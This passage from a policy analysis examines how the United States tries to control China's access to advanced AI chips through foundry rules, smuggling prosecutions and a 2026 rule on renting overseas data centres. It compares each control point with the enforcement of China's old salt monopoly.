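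Chinese buyers found ways around control at this layer. Epoch AI estimates that they stockpiled about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, before American controls on the memory took effect. Based on jumps in revenue, it also suspects two distributors of Samsung memory of supplying smugglers since then, but calls that estimate highly speculative. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, has a version of its chip that probably uses the slower kind of memory found in phones. Epoch AI estimates that this version makes up half of Huawei's output in 2026.

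Nvidia sells largely through server builders and cloud providers, so it often knows only the first buyer. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the example of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for diverting chips. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June. Washington can also ask chip designers to vouch for their buyers. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires any company that wants to sell Nvidia's H200, an older AI chip, to China to certify that the recipient has adequate security procedures.

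Server builders know where their servers are delivered, which companies earlier in the supply chain do not. But there are many server builders, and a new firm can start assembling servers far more easily than it can start making chips.

### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Export controls ordinarily cover goods that leave the country imposing them, but TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. The United States can still control these chips through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies American export law to listed products that foreign factories make using certain American technology or software, or machines derived from it, even if the products never enter the United States.

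Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and pays TSMC to make it. Even if no American firm takes part in the sale and the chip contains no American parts, TSMC needs an American licence to ship it because it used American machines to make it. Every advanced foundry uses such machines, so this rule covers all of them, in theory even SMIC. A version of the rule has kept Huawei from buying TSMC's chips since 2020. In December 2024 BIS added further versions for advanced chips and chip-making equipment, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains.

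A Chinese salt inspector could walk into a plant, but BIS needs the government's consent to do so in Taiwan. It therefore relies on the threat of punishment. The maximum fine is twice the value of the illegal sales, according to TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip*, and Applied Materials paid that maximum. Large unlicensed salt dealers in China risk fines of up to ten times the value of their sales. If a foundry kept half of each dollar of sales as profit, a fine of two dollars per dollar of illegal sales would outweigh the gain only if the foundry expected BIS to catch more than a quarter of those sales.

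Washington could also cut TSMC off from American machines and spare parts, which would cost the company far more than a fine. But American chip designers depend on TSMC, so Washington would probably do this only if the company openly defied it.

### Sophgo's orders

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining equipment. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the designs were Huawei's and that Sophgo had passed them to TSMC as its own, according to TechSpot. The order was worth roughly $500 million, according to the House Select Committee on China (2026). RAND researcher Lennart Heim estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching the design and that most had probably reached Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

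In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a die (a single piece of silicon) that TSMC had made and no inspector had detected. TSMC stopped shipping to its customer Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments, as Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports. Sophgo denied any direct business with Huawei and sent TSMC a report on its internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

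According to Verdict, the United States put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) reports that it was one of 16 companies added that month, partly because of the risk that they would divert chips to Huawei. TSMC cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. The maximum penalty is twice the value of the order, so it would reach $1 billion on a $500 million order. The penalty was still only a possibility when the House committee wrote about it in August 2026, almost two years after the discovery.

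Half a billion dollars is little more than 1 percent of what TSMC earned in the second quarter of 2026, but the dies mattered a great deal to Huawei. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, uses two of these dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for up to 1.45 million chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in all of 2025. In October 2025, TechInsights found dies from TSMC and older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

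The licensed salt factories that leaked their own output did so knowingly, and an audit of their iodine might have caught them. An audit of TSMC would have found nothing wrong, because every wafer had an invoice and a named customer who paid the ordinary price. By all accounts TSMC was deceived, though it had made an earlier Ascend chip for Huawei before the ban and could have compared that design with Sophgo's.

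Investigators can identify the source of a chip more easily than that of salt, because a laboratory can tell TSMC's silicon from SMIC's, while no test could distinguish smuggled iodised salt from legal salt. But somebody has to obtain the finished product first, and by then the chips are in use.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with the rule that lawyers call the foundry due-diligence rule, published as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Until then a foundry could rely on what a customer said about a chip's performance. Now a foundry that wants to export a processor made on a "16/14-nanometre" or finer process must presume that it is a restricted AI chip and needs a licence, wherever the buyer is. That covers most phone processors as well. The foundry can overcome the presumption in three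 ways:

- An approved or authorised designer attests that the chip falls below the restricted performance level.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau, China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory the limit rises in later years, to as many as 40 billion.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved makes the same attestation.

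The transistor limit matters because a foundry can count transistors itself, but to assess performance it must rely partly on what the customer says the chip is for. The presumption is rather like the salt monopoly's transport permits, which meant inspectors did not have to prove where a load came from.

An authorised designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or a listed friendly country and have no ultimate parent in China, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains. It must also give the foundry information to pass to BIS, including a form for vetting end users, according to Wilson Sonsini. Sophgo would have failed the headquarters test, but a front company in a friendly country might pass it if its owners hid their link to China.

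BIS planned to close that gap by vetting designers itself. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have kept its authorised status only if it had applied for approval, and then only for 180 days. A week before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026, partly to give officials more time to process applications. Until then, designers need only meet the criteria to be authorised. BIS expected the delay to lead to about 20 more approved designers.

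### Does the rule still stand?

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate set of worldwide chip controls that the Biden administration had issued in its last week (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The announcement weakened the foundry rule, which depends on a worldwide licence requirement that first appeared in the Diffusion Rule. A foundry could argue that this requirement had lapsed too.

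On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that companies with headquarters in China need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. But front companies are set up to look as if they are not Chinese. In August John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, asked BIS to state plainly that foundries still need licences for designers outside China that BIS has not approved. He thought TSMC and the other foundries had followed this rule all along.

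BIS has treated the rule as being in force, since otherwise it would have had no reason to move a deadline in it. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes a stricter interim rule that BIS issued in November 2026. Under this rule, foundries can no longer infer a chip's performance from the customer's specifications, and designers have to prove that their chips are legal. As a result, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, including makers of chips for phones, televisions and cars.

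The pause also shows that closing an exempt category can hurt legitimate businesses. Shanghai's licences for industrial salt burdened firms that did not intend to sell it as food, and makers of television chips are now in a similar position.

### Chinese chips as the rival source

A foundry rule cannot control chips that Chinese companies make for themselves. Huawei designs most of these, and SMIC makes them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so Epoch AI converts both totals into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. By that measure, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's total is under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent within the estimate's error range.

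Estimates of Huawei's output differ partly because some are in chips and others in dies. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including existing stock. Huawei's current chips use two dies each, so that would be enough for about 800,000 chips, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate. For 2025, The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* gives a projection of 805,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's 800,000.

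Quality is the other limit. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which is four years older. The gap exists because SMIC lacks ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. It has to print fine patterns in several passes with older ones, and it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that SMIC also gets far fewer working dies from each wafer and takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished processor, compared with about three at TSMC.

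Memory is currently a tighter limit than SMIC's factories. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, three times what Huawei would need for millions of dies a month. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026. Another 510,000, a third of the total, rely on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year. Even the 240,000 figure may be too high, since Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making such memory in volume, and that Huawei did not name the source of the memory it was shipping. Huawei admitted in September that it could not meet demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei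 pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

Raw salt competed with the monopoly's salt and required no industry to produce. Chinese chip makers, by contrast, need thousands of machines, many of them foreign, so governments can still restrain them through the machines' suppliers. The comparison with raw salt would be much closer if SMIC's equipment were all made in China.

China may come closer to supplying its own AI chips. Salt deposits stayed in roughly the same places, but Chinese chip production is growing, and the export controls give Beijing and Chinese firms a reason to expand it. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, raised its share of the market for ordinary memory chips from 4 to 10 percent in the year to mid-2026. Huawei plans to make up for SMIC's coarse circuit printing by bonding layers of circuits on top of each other, first in phone chips and from 2030 in AI chips. Epoch AI found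 that American controls do not cover most of the machines for that bonding.

China's salt monopoly absorbed a rival source of supply by steering small sea-salt producers towards plants that added iodine. The United States cannot absorb the Chinese chipmaker SMIC because it has nothing comparable to offer, since it aims to keep advanced chips from China altogether.

Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that Huawei's output will stay small compared with Nvidia's for the rest of the decade. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese firms made for it, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach 11 percent of Nvidia's. In a very optimistic case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia might make in 2028.

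These percentages overstate how tight the controls are for some purposes. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips, and Huawei's 2026 output is equal to 880,000 H100s on paper. Weaker software and demand from Chinese customers who run models rather than train them would reduce the capacity available for training, but what remains could still supply several large training projects. The controls are therefore better at limiting how much AI a country can run than at preventing it from training any one model.

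### The argument over compute as a point of control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute is unusually easy to govern. They wrote that a government with control over it could find out who is training large models, direct computing power towards uses it favours, and enforce rules by cutting off those who break them. They also warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

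Sophgo bought its chips through the most concentrated foundry market in the world, but TSMC didn't know whom it was supplying. A government that regulates a chokepoint producer learns only what the producer knows. The foundry rule tries to fix this by making the producer find out more about its customers. Washington took the same approach to Nvidia's H200 sales.

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argues that the link between a model's training compute and its danger is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will catch the wrong models. Developers can also improve a model after training in ways that a count of training operations doesn't measure. This is a serious objection to compute licensing, which needs a threshold. It matters less for export controls, since a government that wants to deny a rival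 as much computing power as possible doesn't need to know how much compute makes a model dangerous.

The harder objection to export controls is that they strengthen the competitor they are meant to hold back. Nvidia's strongest defence has long been its software, which improved because leading AI companies used it and reported its faults. Chinese developers who cannot buy enough Nvidia chips now have a reason to do the same with Huawei's software. Epoch AI thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest. However, it found that the process was only beginning and that Chinese developers still chose Nvidia when they could get it. Overall, it judges that the controls have made progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei without stopping it.

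## How do restricted AI chips reach forbidden buyers?

Smugglers supply Chinese developers with chips that Nvidia may not sell to China without a licence. Sophgo's orders were unusual because the deception happened at the foundry. In most other known cases, a dealer bought finished chips or servers from a legitimate supplier and then diverted them. The chips were genuine and the supplier was paid, so the crime was sending the goods to a forbidden destination and lying to get them there.

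### The routes

The United States does not require an export licence for every country, so a dealer can order chips for a customer in a country that needs no licence and then send them on to China. Several American prosecutions involve Malaysia or Thailand. In late 2026 the Commerce Department said shipments of advanced chips to five countries would need licences, with an exception for firms headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

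The buyer is often a shell company, which has little real business. One example is Janford Realtor, a Florida company whose name suggested an estate agency. Prosecutors say it sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and agents also stopped 50 H200s (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). The Justice Department charged four people in the case (*U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

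Shell companies usually depend on false declarations in export papers, which state what the goods are and who will use them. Some smugglers describe AI chips as ordinary computer parts, and others name a harmless company as the final user.

Chips can also disappear after an apparently lawful purchase. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company on Nvidia's "no sell" list, had a plausible reason to buy chips in bulk because it rents out computing power. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or may have been somewhere Nvidia did not look. In the United States, some Chinese-owned companies bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to CBS News findings reported in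 Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

Once the chips are in China, dealers can sell them openly, because Chinese law does not forbid it. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a repost of a Financial Times report, describes traders advertising them on the video app Douyin in 2025. "It's like a seafood market," one distributor told the paper. The salt police could search shops as well as lorries, but American agents have no such powers in China, so they have to stop chips before they arrive.

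### How many chips got through?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Its researchers multiplied the number of dealers that journalists had found by a guess at how many chips each one sold.

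About a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, and Huawei made about 200,000 of its own, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. On the median estimate, about one in ten of the chips China acquired that year was smuggled, which happens to match the salt managers' estimate of 10 percent for 1998. But most of the legal Nvidia chips were weaker versions designed to stay under the export limits, so a simple count understates what smuggling added. By CNAS's median estimates, smuggled chips made up 6 percent of China's capacity for running AI models and 10 percent of its capacity for training them.

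Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling through the end of 2025 and got a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents. For the first, it added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second, it used a version of the CNAS method to estimate the size of the resale market inside China.

| Estimate | Period | Chips, median (90% range) | H100 equivalents, median (90% range) |
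|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
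| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The figures for CNAS and for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, are as Epoch AI reports them. The three estimates agree fairly well but are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed from CNAS for the resale half of its estimate.

By Epoch AI's figures, the total computing power of smuggled chips tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, because smugglers had moved to Nvidia's newer and much more powerful B200. Epoch AI also attributes the increase to a rule change. In April 2025, the US government began to require a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for legal sale to China, and Chinese buyers turned to the black market.

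The comparison with salt depends on the denominator. Going by Epoch AI's numbers, China had obtained about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. With 660,000 smuggled ones added, the smuggled share is about 35 percent of the total, and the ends of the range give 19 and 57 percent. This is the closest equivalent to the 10 percent for salt, which was also a share of everything on the Chinese market. The smuggled chips were only about 3 percent of the world's stock of AI computing power, but their share of China's supply matters more for a rule that aims to deny China computing power.

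The diversion half of the estimate depends heavily on two cases. Of the roughly 282,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations, 252,000 come from Megaspeed and from a prosecution linked to the American server maker Super Micro. Neither case has gone to trial. Epoch AI treated them as separate, but on 8 December 2026 prosecutors alleged in new charges that the Super Micro defendants also diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). If both entries include some of the same servers, the total is too high.

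The guess about undetected smuggling matters even more. If 150,000 of the alleged 282,000 really reached China, and investigators and journalists found a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, the total would be 600,000. It would be about 190,000 if they had found 80 percent, and 1.5 million if they had found 10 percent. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. Surveyors could test samples of household salt, but nobody can do the same in Chinese data centres.

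Customs records provide a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Some of the gap could be innocent, since importers usually record where goods were made and exporters record where they are sending them. A server made in Malaysia and sold through another country could appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia without appearing in Malaysia's as an export to China.

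### Three prosecutions

Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation by prosecutors in Houston, targeted a network that smuggled chips from the United States to China. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. More than $50 million in payments came from China. Agents seized over $50 million worth of chips and arrested two other businessmen. Prosecutors accuse one of them of having chips relabelled with the name of a nonexistent company. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for February 2026.

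The 160 million dollars includes chips that never reached China. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 that did. At 25,000 dollars each, roughly the manufacturer's price in similar cases, those would be worth 44 million dollars, a little over a quarter of the total.

The Super Micro case is much larger. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as the final user, and that it then sent many of them to China in unmarked boxes, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

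When the server maker's compliance team came to count the machines in August 2025, the defendants allegedly showed it thousands of non-working replicas, then used some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection. The Justice Department does not name the manufacturer, but it is widely believed to be Super Micro.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw, who is awaiting trial, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. New charges in December 2026 added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese national whose companies allegedly hid the real customers. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The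 Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

On 1 October 2026, agents in California arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small technology company. Prosecutors accuse him of falsifying documents and routing servers worth over 300 million dollars to China by way of other countries, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). An FBI official said that Lui had sold the servers to the Chinese government. Dennis traces the route from Los Angeles through Kuala Lumpur and counts 176 million dollars in wire payments. Lui has not stood trial.

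These investigations were slow by the standards of the salt trade. Prosecutors charged Liaw and the others about ten months after the largest alleged shipments, while Wuxi's inspectors caught some dealers within two months. Even a late arrest did some good with salt, because dealers had to keep selling and families had to keep buying, whereas an AI chip that reaches China stays useful for years.

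### The smuggler's sum for a server

Epoch AI lists two deals for which both the manufacturer's price and the resale price are known. A dealer known as Mike sold 4,800 chips for 230 million dollars, compared with a manufacturer's price of 180 million. Leslie Zhou sold about 2,000 chips for at least 103 million dollars, compared with a manufacturer's price of 50 million. Most AI servers hold eight chips, so the manufacturer's price comes to 300,000 dollars a server in Mike's deal and 200,000 in Zhou's. In a separate case, the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that the defendants ordered 750 servers for about 170 million dollars, or 227,000 each, though 150 of those were not under export control.

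The calculation works as it did for salt, with the same carrying cost of a tenth of the selling price. The fine is the American maximum of twice the value of the sale, so paying it and losing the goods costs a smuggler three times the selling price.

| One eight-chip server | Buying price | Selling price | Left after carrying cost | Break-even chance, seizure only | Break-even chance, seizure and fine |
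|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At Mike's prices | $300,000 | $383,000 | $45,000 | 12% | 4% |
| At Zhou's prices | $200,000 | $412,000 | $171,000 | 41% | 14% |

Smuggling servers earns a smaller profit margin than selling feed salt or industrial salt as food did in Guizhou, because the salt dealers paid a fraction of the price of table salt, while a chip smuggler pays roughly the manufacturer's full price. With seizure as the only penalty, the salt dealers would have broken even at a 65 percent chance of seizure for feed salt and 83 percent for industrial salt. In theory, a moderate chance of seizure should be enough to ruin the chip trade. Operation Gatekeeper seized chips worth about a third of what Hsu's group exported or tried to export. That rate would have made the trade unprofitable at Mike's prices but not at Zhou's. It also comes from a network that agents had already found, so the rate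 across the whole trade must be lower.

The fine is a weaker deterrent than the table suggests. Nicholas Ganjei, the federal prosecutor in Houston, described Hao Global as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", and a court cannot collect twice the value of a sale from such a company. By the time investigators understand what happened, the chips have usually arrived and the buyer has paid. As with the largest salt dealers, prison is probably the greater threat. Conspiracy to violate the export-control law carries up to 20 years in prison, but this threatens only people within reach of American courts.

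Chips are also far easier to move. An eight-chip server weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so at these resale prices it is worth about $3,000 a kilogram. Edible salt at Guizhou's price of 4,000 yuan a tonne was worth about 60 cents a kilogram, or about one five-thousandth as much. At that price, the 788.85 tonnes that police traced to the Chongqing gang would have sold for a little under half a million dollars, slightly more than the price of one smuggled server.

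Chips are much less bulky than salt, so inspectors are less likely to catch them in transit. If a tenth of an eight-million-tonne salt market was illegal, dealers had to move 800,000 tonnes a year past roadside checks, warehouses and shops. The 280,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 would fill 35,000 servers weighing about 4,600 tonnes, which a cargo plane carrying 100 tonnes could move in fewer than fifty flights. Searching lorries suited salt but would find very few of these chips. Inspectors can learn more from papers, payments and customers, although smugglers falsify the papers. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect because smugglers combine several tactics, each of which makes the others harder to detect.

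### Who loses when a chip goes astray?

Illegal salt took customers from the provincial salt companies, but the chip designer and the server builder still collect the full price for a server that reaches China through a front company. Nvidia may also benefit a little, since a developer who trains models on smuggled chips keeps using Nvidia's software instead of Huawei's.

Like TSMC, Nvidia loses little by refusing a doubtful customer while demand exceeds supply. It therefore has less reason to ignore warning signs about a buyer, but still no reason of its own to spend money looking for them.

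Sales and compliance staff can also have opposing interests within a company, whereas a salt company's salesmen and inspectors both wanted to stop smugglers. Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan, said the Super Micro defendants had acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". If the allegations are true, a co-founder and board member was deceiving his own firm's compliance staff, who could have blocked 2.5 billion dollars of business.

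Getting caught does hurt a company. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reports that Super Micro's shares plunged when the charges became public. The company dismissed Sun, cut ties with the other defendants and pointed out that prosecutors had not charged it. *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* (Gerut, 2026) reports that two board members began an internal investigation. But shareholders can punish a company only after the smuggling becomes known, so the risk of a fall in share price is a weaker deterrent than losing money on every illegal sale.

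Super Micro, Dell and Asus told the Financial Times in 2025 that they followed all export rules and acted against partners who did not. The newspaper had no evidence that the companies knew where their products had ended up. Nvidia called reports of such smuggling schemes "far-fetched" in December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling $2.5 Billion of AI Tech*, three months before prosecutors described thousands of replica servers in a warehouse.

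Nvidia visits some buyers, though not always to catch smugglers. Its count of Megaspeed's machines revealed that 50,000 chips may be missing. But when a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, the size of the order triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts all 2,400 chips in that order as smuggled. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that by October 2026, American officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers.

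The companies have a fair point that they cannot follow a server after they sell it. But the Super Micro audit only had to check whether the machines in the warehouse were real, and it failed while the servers were supposedly still with the first buyer.

### The export police

Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the agency's enforcement arm had a budget of 122 million dollars and 299 positions for the 2026 fiscal year. Only 25 of its officials worked abroad, up from 12 export control officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The whole agency, which also issues the licences and writes the rules, had a budget of 235 million dollars, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 were worth more than twice that amount.

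BIS (2025) reported in its budget request that each enforcement officer was handling 26 cases on average, with another 19 leads waiting. Kessler told Congress that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Taken literally, that would mean about 30,000 people, more than the salt police ever had. For 2027, the administration asked for 669 positions, 65 of them overseas, and a budget of $301 million.

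There were about 84 salt police for each of the 299 BIS positions, but the two forces did different jobs. The salt police total of 25,000 is uncertain, and it covers inspectors who looked for one cheap product in millions of shops, restaurants and homes. BIS enforces controls on every kind of sensitive export, so only some of its staff work on chips. But it also gets help from the FBI, the customs service and sellers' compliance departments, which the 299 positions don't include. Chip smuggling also involves fewer, larger deals, and one good investigation can expose thousands of servers.

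Comparing staff with the value of the illegal trade partly accounts for that. If Epoch AI's median of 280,000 chips for 2025 is right, and they cost about 31,000 dollars each as in the Super Micro case, smugglers moved nearly nine billion dollars' worth. That is about 29 million dollars for each enforcement position, even if nobody at BIS worked on anything else. For salt, there were 25,000 inspectors and 800,000 tonnes of illegal trade, or 32 tonnes per inspector, worth around 20,000 dollars at Guizhou's prices. The salt figures come from different years, but no plausible correction would close a gap of more than a thousandfold.

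## Could cloud providers enforce limits on computing power?

A Chinese developer does not need to smuggle a server if it can rent one abroad. The chips stay in Malaysia, for example, while the developer sends its data and programs there over a network and gets the results back. Cloud providers and other data-centre operators are therefore another possible chokepoint, further down the chain than the foundries and chip designers. The salt monopoly never faced this problem, because people had to have the salt itself to use it.

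American export law allowed such rentals for years because it dealt with moving things across borders. The law firm Wiley's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to January 2009, when BIS advised that export rules did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud. BIS confirmed that view in 2014, long before it restricted AI chips. Chinese companies have needed a licence to buy advanced chips abroad since November 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes, but until November 2026 they could rent identical chips from a foreign owner without one. Rented chips were in effect exempt, and they were a much closer substitute for purchased chips than industrial salt was for table salt.

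### The rule of November 2026

The United States closed much of this gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

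The rule still controls the chips, not the rental service. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

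The duty can therefore fall on a chip designer, a server builder, a distributor or the data centre's operator. An operator that buys chips for a lawful purpose and later rents them to a Chinese company also needs a licence, because the rule covers changes of use, even by people who took no part in the original export. Suppliers cannot protect themselves by asking no questions, because "knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable.

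Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which for each chip is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s, which would fill 42 eight-chip servers. The wording refers to compute supplied to "companies", so several small Chinese customers of one data centre presumably count together.

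Operators must also add up the compute they supply from "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Otherwise an operator could put 750 H100s in each of ten buildings and never need a licence. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up key issues, and says the industry should consider sending BIS comments on them. For example, it is unclear whether the data centres of ten unrelated operators become linked when one customer connects their clusters.

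Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

The same rule introduced the licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of diversion is high. Exporters who use the exemption for American companies there must file monthly reports, according to Stan. Washington may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

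The rule may not cover data centres inside the United States. Stan describes it as covering any data centre anywhere, but the licence applies to exports, re-exports and transfers, and chips that never leave the country do not obviously undergo any of these. Wiley describes the new controls as covering certain foreign data centres, which fits this narrower reading.

### What Chinese laboratories stand to lose

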